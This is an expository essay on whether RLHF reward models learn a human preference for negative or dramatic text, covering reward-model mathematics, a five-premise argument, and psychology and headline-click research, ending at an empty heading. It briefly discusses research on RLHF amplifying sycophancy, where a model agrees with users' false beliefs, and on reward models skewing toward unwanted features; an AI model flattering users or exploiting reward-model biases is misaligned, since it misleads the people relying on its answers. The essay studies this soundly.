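# Do reward models trained on human judgments prefer negative and dramatic content?

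## Reward models and the argument for inherited negativity

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Human annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to predict their choices from many thousands of examples. Developers then tune a language model so that its answers earn high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF matters most for qualities that can't be checked mechanically. Automatic checks can verify arithmetic and code, but Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, that they can't determine which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

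Judgments of tone could also be affected by what psychologists call negativity bias, the tendency of negative things to affect people more than positive things of equal size. If annotators bring that bias to their comparisons, a reward model might learn to give high scores to gloomy, quarrelsome or frightening text, and a language model tuned to maximize those scores might produce more of it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on several steps, any of which could fail, and the word "negative" covers quite different properties of a text.

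### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which one the annotator chose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first tried having annotators score text out of ten. Good annotators used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's output changed, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of four continuations instead. Annotators now usually compare two answers.

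Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that a label marks the chosen answer only as better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let annotators say that one answer is slightly or much better, but developers commonly reduce this to a simple choice between the two before training. The label is then the same whether an annotator found the rejected answer slightly too gloomy or appalling.

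To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats each answer as having a hidden score r, and makes the chance of a win depend on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores 1 point higher and about 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes none of these probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not change the result of tuning either. Scores can therefore be compared only between answers to the same prompt, so a low score for an answer about cancer and a high score for an answer about kittens are not evidence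 that the model penalizes grim subjects.

The network itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the pairs, the loss

−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When the network already scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, the loss is close to zero and the pair has little further effect on training. When the order is wrong, the loss is large and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The formula has no term for truth, helpfulness or tone, so any feature of the text that helps to predict the labels will lower the loss, whether or not the developers had it in mind. Lambert's lecture likewise describes the resulting score as a single number that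 compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface used for the comparison.

### Tuning against the score

The language model that developers tune is the policy. Chasing the score without restraint would take it into strange text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

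maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model the policy started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

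This problem has an exact solution. Collect the two terms under one average, and the objective becomes a constant minus β times the divergence between π and one particular distribution. The best policy is therefore that distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Tuning, in other words, takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of belief, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. For two answers to the same prompt Z drops out, and the odds between them change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/β). A small gap in score can thus become a large gap in frequency when β is small. Actual training only approximates the formula, since the optimiser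 is imperfect and the network finite.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, a method from Rafailov and colleagues. It expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities and fits these directly to the preference pairs. The same bias in the labels can still reach the policy, without passing through a separate reward model.

Training with a reward model can steer a policy toward negative text as effectively as toward positive text, as a bug demonstrated. Ziegler and colleagues had asked annotators to choose the "most positive and happy continuation" of a story and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A change to the code then reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Overnight, the policy learned to write fluent text of the kind that the annotators had rated lowest.

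### Five things that "negative" can mean

People who worry about negativity in language models may mean grim subjects, an unpleasant tone, emotional intensity, quarrels or warnings. These often occur together, as in tabloid headlines, so it is easy to measure one and report it as another.

The prompt often determines whether the topic is grim, as with cancer or war. Both answers in a pair then share the topic, and any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out when their scores are compared. Topic matters mainly when the prompt leaves it open, as in a request for a story about anything.

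Valence is how positive or negative a text is, and arousal is how emotionally intense it is. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) describes valence as a scale from pleasant to unpleasant and arousal as a scale from calm to excited, and traces both to work on the connotations of words that began in the 1950s. Much of the measurement relies on large surveys in which people rate single words. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions for one such survey, in which participants rated how they felt while reading each word, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy). This survey therefore measured valence as a word's effect on the reader. A program that averages such word ratings can misjudge whole sentences. For example, the word "cancer" would make "the scan found no cancer" score as more negative,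 even though the sentence reports good news.

A text can be negative without being intense. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives sadness a valence of −0.896 and an arousal of −0.424 on scales where zero is the midpoint, so sadness is very unpleasant but fairly calm. Across a whole vocabulary, though, *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) describes a V-shaped relation, in which words at either extreme of valence usually have high arousal. A researcher who picks the most negative texts in a collection will therefore tend to pick intense ones too, and has to separate the two deliberately.

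Conflict involves parties who oppose each other. Journalists have long treated it as a news value, a criterion for judging whether an event is worth reporting. *News Values*, a page of teaching material, lists conflict, drama and bad news separately. Drama is not always bad news, since a dramatic court case can end well. Here, "drama preference" means that a reward model scores conflict-laden or emotionally intense text above calmer text that conveys the same facts.

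Finally, a warning gives information about a possible danger. In *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) separated such information from negative tone. They wrote versions of product descriptions that differed in one key sentence, then asked a first group of readers whether each key sentence was negative in tone and, separately, whether it described a potential danger. For a computer program, the threatening version said that pressing control keys during installation might damage the hard disk, which could help a reader avoid the damage. The merely negative version said that the manual was complex and the program slow to master.

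Suppose a user writes, "I have had a headache for three days. Could it be a brain tumour?" The subject is grim no matter how the model replies. The entries below are rough illustrations.

| Possible answer | Valence | Arousal | Conflict | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tumours are a rare cause of headache. See a doctor today if you also have weakness, confusion or changed vision." | Neutral | Low | No | Yes |
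| "Don't wait! This could be the first sign of something deadly!" | Negative | High | No | Yes |
| "Three days of pain is miserable, and these headaches do tend to drag on." | Negative | Low | No | No |
| "Wonderful news! It's nothing at all, so forget about it!" | Positive | High | No | No |
| "Doctors and insurers are at war over who gets a brain scan." | Negative | Fairly high | Yes | No |

An annotator who picks the first answer over the fourth has chosen the one that contains the warning and is also calmer. That choice isn't a taste for negativity, because some alarm is warranted, and a good answer conveys it in proportion to the real danger.

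Drama and warnings can also vary separately in summaries of good news. A city council votes five to four to build a new children's wing at the hospital. One summary reads, "The council approved a new children's wing by five votes to four." Another reads, "A bitterly split council forced through the children's wing by a single vote." The second adds conflict and intensity but no warning. A third might report the vote in neutral language and add a warning from engineers at the meeting that the fire doors in the old wing fail the safety code. If annotators liked the third summary best and the second least, a study that grouped all "negative" content together might find no effect.

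### The inheritance claim in five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the worry becomes an argument:

1. People give extra weight to negative and dramatic content.
2. That weight carries over when they judge which of two answers is better.
3. The datasets that developers collect contain pairs that differ in this way, and labels that favour the more negative or dramatic answer.
4. The reward model learns to score such answers higher, and learns it from the labels.
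5. Tuning against the reward model raises the amount of such content in the policy's outputs.

The conclusion that RLHF passes a human negativity bias on to language models needs all five premises, and each needs its own support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out an argument with the same structure for another bias, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Much of their mathematics does not depend on which bias is studied, so it helps specify what the later premises require.

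Premise 1 is about attention and memory. *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, an article on storytelling in science communication, defines negative information bias as disproportionate attention to negatively valenced information and likens it to the journalist's interest in bad news. Finding that people gave no more weight to bad items than to good ones of the same strength would weaken the premise. The effect might also be real but narrower than the premise. *From Storytelling to Facebook* treats negative content, threats and disgust as three candidate biases, and distinguishes what people remember of a story from what they choose to pass on. If only threats had the effect, annotators might reward warnings but not gloom or quarrels.

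Annotators, however, are asked to judge text, and people can find something gripping without judging it good. Premise 2 therefore needs a reason why readers would also rate gripping text as the better answer. Boyer and Parren suggest that a source that mentions danger may seem more competent than one that does not. Their participants read two descriptions side by side and said which author was more competent, which is similar to what annotators do. The premise would be doubtful if the same people who click on alarming text chose the calmer version when asked to compare. It would also be doubtful if the wording of the task determined which text annotators chose. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, told annotators to pick the happiest continuation, which left them little room to express a bias towards grim text, whatever they found gripping.

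Two findings would count against premise 3. The first is a shortage of "mixed pairs", in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. Shapira and colleagues observe that only these pairs can create a difference in reward between the two kinds of answer. If both answers in nearly every pair are equally mild, the dataset will barely record even a strong preference for drama among annotators. This could happen because, as Lambert notes, developers like to collect comparisons on answers from the model family they are training, and such answers may all sound much alike. The second finding would be that labels favour the calmer answer in mixed pairs when length, accuracy and other qualities are equal.

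In the analysis of Shapira and colleagues, the direction of the reward gap depends on the average log-odds of winning, log(P/(1 − P)), across mixed pairs, rather than on the share of comparisons won. Suppose that ten alarming answers are each compared with the same calm one. Annotators prefer nine of them by 60 to 40 and reject the tenth, which is hysterical, by 99 to 1. The alarming answers win 54% of the comparisons, yet their average log-odds is about −0.09, and a reward model that fitted these choices perfectly would give them a slightly lower average score than the calm answer. Annotators can therefore have a mild general preference for drama while the reward model penalises it on average.

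The argument depends heavily on the last phrase of premise 4, "from the labels". A reward model starts as a language model, and associations from its original training text may affect its scores before it is trained on any human judgments. Or the labels may reward something that often accompanies alarm, such as detail, rather than alarm itself. The natural test is a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a procedure for making these pairs. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen the feature, and a second rewrite produces a new baseline, so that both versions have been rewritten. The "skew rate" is how often the reward model scores the strengthened version higher. The "miscalibration rate" is how often its choices disagree with the human majority on the same pairs.

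Premise 4 would fail if reward models showed no skew towards the more negative or dramatic version, or if they showed one that people did not share. For example, if a reward model picked the alarming version in 70 pairs out of 100 and human majorities picked it in 40, something would be wrong with the reward model, but inherited human negativity bias would be a poor explanation. It would also be a poor explanation for a skew that was already present in the pretrained base model and that training on labels left unchanged.

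For premise 5 the solution of the RLHF objective gives an exact condition. Let a be the share of alarming answers that the reference model gives to some prompt. Let M1 be the average of exp(r/β) among those alarming answers and M0 the average among the others. After ideal tuning the share becomes

a · M1 / (a · M1 + (1 − a) · M0)

which is larger than a exactly when M1 exceeds M0, provided that the reference model produces answers of both kinds. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look different.) Under a strong penalty the condition comes down to which kind of answer has the higher average score. Under a weak one, a few alarming answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the averages and reverse the direction. In either case tuning amplifies a bias that the reward already contains and cannot originate one. If the reference model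 never writes alarming answers to a prompt, multiplication leaves the share at zero.

If a policy's outputs were no more negative than those of its starting model on the same prompts, that would be evidence against premise 5. Before RLHF, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers, which can itself change the model's tone. Comparing the policy with the base model would wrongly attribute any such change to the reward model. The tone of a finished chatbot is even weaker evidence because it reflects every stage of training.

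### The rival hypothesis

Annotators may instead reward pleasant or neutral answers, and this is at least as easy to argue. They read as stand-ins for a user who wants help, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour the response that feels more supportive or face-saving. Written instructions may have the same effect, since guidelines that ask for harmless answers give annotators a reason to mark down shocking text. Premise 1 can still be true on this hypothesis, because people could look longer at bad news and still choose the kind answer when asked which is better. The reward gap would then have the opposite sign, and tuning would make the policy's output more pleasant or more neutral. A preference for pleasant text should show up as higher valence, and a preference for neutral text as lower arousal.

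The two hypotheses are not the only possibilities. An annotator could value a warning for its usefulness and still want it in a gentle voice, which would produce a positive effect for mentions of danger and a negative one for dark tone. The sign could also depend on the prompt. Shapira and colleagues analyse a bias toward endorsing whatever stance the user has signalled. A similar bias toward matching the user's mood would reward cheerful answers to cheerful users and dark answers to frightened ones. The average effect over all prompts might then be near zero, even though the users most prone to alarm received the darkest answers.

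## Negativity bias in laboratory experiments and in news selection

Of the five premises, the claim that people give extra weight to negative and dramatic content has the most research behind it. Psychologists have tested it with money, smells, photographs and electric shocks, and communication researchers have tested it with television reports and millions of clicks on headlines. "Extra weight" can mean that a reader reacts more strongly to bad news, notices it sooner, remembers it longer or clicks on it more often, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others.

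### Four ways for bad to outweigh good

In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman (2001) argued that people and other animals generally give more weight to negative things than to positive ones. They divided this tendency into four components: potency, steeper gradients, dominance and differentiation.

Potency means that a bad event has more effect than a good event of equal objective size, as when losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases. Rozin and Royzman also cite research on American presidential elections, in which economic downturns reduced votes for the incumbent's party while upturns had almost no effect. Any claim about potency needs a scale, such as money, on which the good and bad events are equally large, and most of what people read has no such scale.

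The gradient component of negativity bias is that a bad thing gets worse faster as it approaches, in space or time, than a good thing gets better. In 1948 Brown measured, at several distances, how hard rats pulled towards food or away from an electric shock at the end of an alley. The pull away from the shock rose more steeply as the rats got closer. Rozin and Royzman call the evidence for this component minimal, and they report a simpler explanation from the psychologist Neal Miller. The shock is external and gets nearer as the rat approaches, whereas the rat's hunger stays much the same wherever it stands.

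Dominance is about mixtures. If v is how good or bad something feels, dominance means that

v(good and bad together) < v(good) + v(bad)

Suppose that losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. Those amounts already allow for potency, so the two events should cancel out when they happen together. If the combination still feels bad, the loss has dominated. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four components. They point out that a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

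Differentiation means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. The vocabulary for bad qualities, for example, is more varied.

Dominance is the component most relevant to long answers, since one frightening sentence could colour a reader's impression of an otherwise reassuring page, but that wouldn't necessarily make the reader like the page more. The cockroach has such a large effect because it makes people refuse the meal, and annotators who gave extra weight to unpleasant passages might likewise reject the answers that contain them.

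### The case for a general law

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) proposed that the greater power of bad things may be a general principle of psychology. The paper uses "stronger" to mean having larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects than good things of the same type. It offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal that overlooks a predator even once may die, which is a greater loss than a missed meal.

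Evidence of negativity bias comes from very different parts of life. In one diary study, people tended to feel worse the day after a bad day, but a good day had no noticeable effect on the next one. In a smell experiment, observers who saw only people's videotaped faces were most accurate at recognising their reactions when the smell was unpleasant. A study of neighbours found that living close together increased the chance of becoming enemies even more than the chance of becoming friends.

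Some of the best-known examples of negativity bias are weaker evidence than they seem. About a year after the event, lottery winners were no happier than a comparison group, while people paralysed in accidents were less happy. But Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that a lottery win and paralysis are events of equal size. They put more trust in diary studies, which include all the events of a day, and in experiments that match the good and bad outcomes in size.

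Baumeister and colleagues started from roughly 100 replies to a request for suggestions on a psychologists' mailing list, because a keyword search for "good" and "bad" would have been useless. They also looked for patterns in the opposite direction and found hardly any. Even so, colleagues who are asked for examples of an effect will mostly remember successful demonstrations of it. The review is therefore good evidence that the bias occurs in many settings, but not a reliable guide to its average size. Baumeister and colleagues also thought that good can prevail "by superior force of numbers", because many good events together can outweigh a single bad one.

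### Badness, rarity and intensity

Bad events are usually rarer than good ones, and often more intense, so their rarity or intensity could explain why people react to them more strongly. Information theory measures the surprise of an event with probability p as −log2(p) bits. If one message in ten brings bad news, a bad message carries about 3.3 bits and a good one about 0.15. A reader who cared only about surprise would then give far more attention to each bad message than to each good one, and would do the reverse where good news was scarce.

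Some experiments control for these differences. *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain* describes an experiment in which electrodes recorded people's brain activity as they sorted pictures into positive and negative. Negative pictures produced a larger response than positive ones, even though the two kinds were equally probable, extreme and arousing. Rozin and Royzman describe a 1991 experiment by Pratto and John in which people had to name the ink colour of words. They took longer when the word named an undesirable trait than when it named a desirable one. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how common and how extreme the traits were, and people later recalled more of the undesirable words.

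In these tasks, negative material draws attention even though it has no value to the participant. *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* describes Yechiam and Hochman's theory that losses make people attend more closely to a task than equal gains do, even when people don't consider the losses more important.

The laboratory experiments closest to ordinary reading use stories. In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads a story and retells it to another, who retells it to a third, and so on. According to *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, people in such an experiment recalled more information from stories with negative events than from stories with positive ones. They also made ambiguous events negative as they retold the stories, which goes beyond remembering negative events better.

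### Bodily reactions to television news

Earlier studies of negativity bias had mainly tested young white Americans. In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), Soroka, Fournier and Nir tested 1,156 people in 17 countries, covering every continent except Antarctica. According to Khan's *Why does so much news seem negative?* (2019), to avoid relying on students, the team recruited in marketplaces in Ghana and set up its equipment in a shed on a construction compound in India.

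Each participant watched seven BBC World News reports in random order on a laptop. Five were international, including one on zoo gorillas returning to the wild and another on a war crimes investigation (Warren, 2019, *People’s responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market*). The other two concerned the participant's own country, one positive and one negative. Sensors on the fingers recorded skin conductance and pulse. Skin conductance rises with sweating and indicates arousal. The researchers used the pulse to calculate heart rate variability, which they took as a sign of attention.

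On average, both measures were higher during negative reports. The effect on skin conductance was tiny but precisely estimated, with a standardised coefficient of 0.042 (confidence interval 0.032 to 0.052). Individuals varied a great deal. Khan reports that roughly two in five participants showed either no bias or a bias towards positive news, and Warren adds that the country where people lived explained little of the variation. Each person's estimate is based on only seven clips, so part of this spread is probably measurement error.

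The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* notes that the bias did not reach statistical significance in every country. This is weak evidence for real national differences, because an average of 68 participants per country is too few to detect a small effect reliably. A more serious limitation is that everyone watched British-made reports, as MinnPost's *Worldwide, humans are more responsive to negative news, study suggests* (2019) points out. Captions translated the reports for viewers who did not speak English, but people may respond differently to the style of their own broadcasters.

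Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated part of the experiment in the Netherlands. They showed four of the original clips to 104 people and got usable skin-conductance data from 97. The negative clips were about a fire that destroyed a small town in Peru and food shortages in Niger, and the positive ones were about the gorillas and an 11-year-old film-maker. The coefficient was 0.019, less than half the original, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.056. This result is compatible with both the original effect and no effect.

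The Dutch team also found that participants frowned more during the negative clips, as measured by electrodes above the eyebrow, and said those clips made them feel worse. However, they rated the positive clips as more arousing. A claim that negative news is more arousing therefore needs to specify whether it refers to sweat gland activity or the viewer's own experience. The viewer's experience seems at least as relevant to the claim that people find bad news gripping, and in this study it was evidence against that claim.

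### What editors choose

News seems like obvious evidence for the premise, since editors have to attract audiences and much of what they publish is bad news. Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), the classic study of how editors choose stories, used Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus to develop a list of twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news. Negativity was one of them. Others included size, unexpectedness, clarity and the involvement of powerful countries or people.

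They attributed negativity in the news mainly to the nature of bad events, and little to readers enjoying it. Bad events tend to happen fast, which suits a daily paper. A bridge takes years to build, with nothing to report on most days, but it can collapse between one edition and the next. People also agree more readily that a collapse is bad than that a new bridge is good, and they expect it less. Editors who cared only about speed, clarity and surprise would therefore still print a lot of bad news.

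Harcup and O'Neill tested the list on British newspapers in 2001 and replaced it with ten news values, including both bad news and good news. Their 2017 revision had fifteen, with conflict and drama as separate values, and added "shareability", or how likely a story is to spread on social media. A single event can satisfy many of these at once. An earthquake that kills a thousand people is bad news, but it is also large, surprising and dramatic, with striking pictures, so researchers can't tell from its place on the front page which of these qualities put it there.

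Commercial pressure gives editors a reason to choose stories that attract readers. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article, argues that broadcasters lead with crime and violence because such stories hold an audience. Soroka told Khan that academics had instead explained negative coverage by supposing that "journalists were angry people and skeptics". Editors might also print bad news because they feel a duty to expose wrongdoing, or because their competitors have printed it.

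International comparisons suggest that readers' tastes only partly explain why news is negative. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, cite research on COVID-19 in which 91% of coverage by American outlets was negative, against 54% elsewhere. In their own data, covering more than six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, American political posts were less negative than those from the other countries. A national appetite for bad news would not easily explain both results. Only about one post in eight was negative, so the impression that news is overwhelmingly grim may not hold for everything outlets publish.

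### The Upworthy headline experiments

To learn what readers want, a researcher needs to hold the event constant and vary the wording. Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, did this routinely. Its editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story, picked the most promising, and showed each visitor one of these at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They explored a small part of the data, then registered their predictions before receiving the rest.

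The main analysis used 12,448 experiments with about 54,000 headlines, which visitors saw over 205 million times and clicked nearly 2.8 million times. A dictionary program counted the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These are relative changes in a small number. The average headline got a click on 1.39% of viewings, so one more negative word would bring it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 viewings. Other features mattered more. On a common scale, the effect of headline length was more than twice that of negative words. In one experiment, two headlines for the same story each contained a word the dictionary lists as negative, but the one ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while the one calling something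 "incredibly troubling" had a rate of 0.66%.

Robertson and colleagues treat the effect as causal, and random assignment does rule out differences between visitors and between stories as explanations. But editors chose which headlines contained negative words. A headline with "crushed" may also be more personal or arouse more curiosity, which could account for some of its clicks. The analysis controls for length and reading difficulty but not for everything else that headline writers vary. Isolating negativity would require counterfactual pairs, in which two headlines differ only in how negative they are.

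Word counts add some noise. The program counted "kind" as positive in a headline containing the phrase "kind of important", and a swear word as negative where it was slang for "stuff". The second most common positive word, "pretty", is often an adverb, as in "pretty bad". Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other dictionaries and with a different way of handling negation, so the main finding does not depend on one word list.

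The results for separate emotions fit a simple negativity bias less well. The researchers predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would increase clicks and that words associated with joy would reduce them. The last column shows the change in the odds of a click when the share of words associated with each emotion rises by one standard deviation.

| Emotion | Prediction | Change in the odds of a click |
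|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More clicks | +0.7% |
| Fear | More clicks | −0.7% |
| Anger | More clicks | No clear effect |
| Joy | Fewer clicks | −0.9% |

Frightening words in headlines reduced clicks, which is surprising if negativity bias evolved to keep animals alive, because signs of danger should then attract the most attention. The findings also count against a general preference for emotional intensity, since fear is intense and sadness, which increased clicks, is fairly calm. Moral language, which often accompanies quarrels, also reduced clicks.

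An exploratory part of the analysis gives some support to the idea that drama attracts readers. Headlines whose words suggested combined emotions such as outrage and disapproval received more clicks. The researchers examined 24 such combinations without preregistering predictions, so some of these results could be due to chance. They also suggest that anger and fear may matter more for what people share than for what they read, because reading is private and sharing tells others something about the person who shares.

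### Other sites and other readers

Upworthy and its audience were unusual. The site presented itself as a source of positive news, which makes its readers' response to negative words more striking, but it also depended on headlines written to go viral. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, an analysis of 43,932 headlines from randomised trials, also finds that negativity attracts readers and that mentions of group identity add to the effect.

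In contrast to the Upworthy result, *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports no average effect of negative language across more than 150,000 randomised headline tests from 398 news platforms. The effect varied widely, with negative wording helping on some platforms and hurting on others, and neither the platforms' content nor their structure explained the variation. Because it covers so many platforms, this result is a better guide to news readers in general than the result from Upworthy alone.

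Five experiments with 8,369 people, described in the same work, suggest that the difference comes from readers' goals. When people were looking for credible information, negative language made them suspect an attempt to manipulate them, and they engaged with it less. But it could make a headline more appealing when they wanted to enjoy themselves. If this is right, people may not have a single preference for negative text that carries over from one task to another. An annotator looking for the most reliable answer would have a different goal from someone browsing for fun.

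Evidence from social media is also mixed. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negativity increases sharing, by amounts that vary with the news site and platform, and that users are more inclined to share negative political articles about the opposing side. Talaga and colleagues found no overall effect on shares in their Facebook data, where negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts.

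The study compares posts about different events, so it can't separate the effect of negative wording from that of grim subjects, as headline experiments can. Its "non-negative" category also combines neutral and positive posts. And some readers may find it awkward to react to a report of a death, however closely they read it. These limits make the 15% a poor estimate of how negative wording affects interest. Still, the finding shows that someone training a system on Facebook reactions to news could not assume that negative posts would score higher.

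Individual differences in negativity bias persist outside the laboratory. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months. Their data included every story that appeared in a user's feed and showed which ones the user opened. Without a record of the unopened stories, a user who preferred bad news could not be distinguished from one who was simply offered a lot of it.

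Noh and Soroka examined whether an interest in negative news is a lasting trait or a state that changes with moods and events. They found lasting differences between users in how strongly they favoured negative stories. *Individual-level differences in negativity biases in news selection* describes an earlier survey in the United States, Canada and Sweden, which also found that some of these differences persist over time and that context has an effect.

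The SmartNews feeds reflected the same differences because the app personalised them based on users' past choices. A reader who prefers bad news will therefore see more of it and is almost certain to open more of it later. Clicks from such an app depend partly on which stories the app showed, so they are a poor measure of preference for optimising a language model for an audience.

*The Paradox of Negative News* argues that people pay attention to negative news at first but may start to avoid it after enough exposure. This could explain why people click on negative headlines in experiments, yet commonly complain that the news is too depressing to follow. A headline test records a single choice, so it would miss any later avoidance.

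### Evidence for a positive bias

Psychologists have also documented biases towards the positive. Rozin and Royzman concede this, citing Matlin and Stang's book-length review of the evidence, *The Pollyanna Principle* (1978). People use positive words more often than negative ones, report more positive experiences and generally view the world positively.

Dodds and colleagues tested the claim about words on a large scale in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015). They took common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news, social media and song lyrics, and asked native speakers to rate how happy each word made them feel. In every collection, the ratings leaned happy. Talaga and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't account for the events that a text reports. A text with a cheerful vocabulary can still report terrible things, just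 as good news can contain the word "cancer".

People can use more positive words than negative ones and still respond more strongly to the negative. In Upworthy's headlines, positive words were slightly more common (2.83% of all words, against 2.62% for negative words), but negative words attracted more clicks. Rozin and Royzman credit the psychologist Guido Peeters and colleagues with an explanation for both patterns. Most experiences are good, so it makes sense to expect the next one to be good too, and to stay alert for the rare exception that could do serious harm.

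The positivity offset is the tendency to respond to nearly neutral things as if they were mildly good. It is a more direct challenge because it concerns reactions to single things, not their frequency. John Cacioppo and colleagues proposed that one mental system responds to good things and another to bad things. In their account, the positive system is more active when little is happening, but the negative system's response grows faster as things become more intense. *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* describes the two responses in the same way.

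A version with straight lines and invented numbers shows the consequence. Let x be the strength of a good or bad stimulus, the same for both:

positive response = 1 + x

negative response = 1.5x

At a strength of 1, the positive response is 2 and the negative one is 1.5, so a mild compliment and an equally mild insult leave a slightly pleasant impression. At a strength of 2, both responses are 3. At 4, the negative response is 6 and the positive one is 5, so the insult outweighs the compliment. Rozin and Royzman cite studies that fit this pattern. When people formed impressions of others, negative information dominated only if both the good and the bad information were strong.

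The theory predicts that the direction of the bias in text depends on how strong the material is. A report of a massacre may affect readers more than a report of a rescue, but a mildly pleasant paragraph about tax returns would affect them more than a mildly gloomy one. Many requests to a language model involve similarly mild material. Psychologists established the bias using shocks and lost money, which are strong enough that the negative response is most likely to dominate.

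### How large, general and specific the bias is

The first premise is only partly true in the form that the argument about reward models needs. On average, people react somewhat more to negative things. Careful experiments have found this when the positive and negative items were equally rare and equally intense, so to that extent the bias is due to valence. The evidence that it extends to choosing what to read is much less consistent, with a small effect at Upworthy and none on average across 398 platforms.

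The evidence that people prefer dramatic content is weaker still. Frightening headlines did not do better than sad ones at Upworthy, as they should have if people simply wanted intense emotion. Fear did not help headlines at all, which suggests that people don't want just any negative emotion either. Research on political sharing and group identity gives some support for a preference for conflict, but readers in those studies had a side to take, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't involve one.

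If annotators' choices followed Upworthy's clicks, which is a generous assumption, one extra negative word would multiply an answer's odds of winning by 1.023. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with that word would beat an otherwise identical answer in 50.6% of comparisons. Researchers would need about 60,000 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. Whole passages could differ by more than one word, and the effects might add up.

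Even a preference that small would matter if a reward model learned it. Odds of 1.023 correspond to a score gap of about 0.023. With a penalty strength β of 0.05, ideal tuning would multiply the odds of the more negative answer over the other by nearly 1.6.

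## Attending to content versus judging it better

The estimate that an answer with one extra negative word would win 50.6% of comparisons assumed that annotators respond to answers as Upworthy's visitors responded to headlines. Premise 2 makes a similar claim, that the weight people give to negative content as readers carries over when they judge which of two answers is better. The argument depends on this premise more than on any other, because a reward model learns about people's preferences only through their labels. A bias that affects only what people look at, and not how they label answers, would not affect the model.

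### What a label records

A person can notice, click on, remember, enjoy or endorse a text, and often does some of these without the others. The bodily reactions to news described earlier, like those in Soroka and McAdams's *News, Politics, and Negativity* (2015), are evidence of noticing. A click reflects a guess about a text the person has not read yet. Recall tests measure memory, and people's reports of how they felt measure enjoyment. Endorsing a text means judging it good for some purpose, and people can endorse a text they did not enjoy. For example, a patient may find a surgeon's letter upsetting, remember it for years and still consider it a model of clear explanation.

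An annotator's label records which answer the annotator judged better, not how long they looked at each one or how strongly they reacted to it. Those reactions affect the label only if they change the judgment. They could, because an annotator who has read two long answers has to compare them partly from memory and may remember an alarming passage best. But they may remember it as the worst part of the answer, in which case the extra attention counts against the answer.

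### The news people open and the news they say they want

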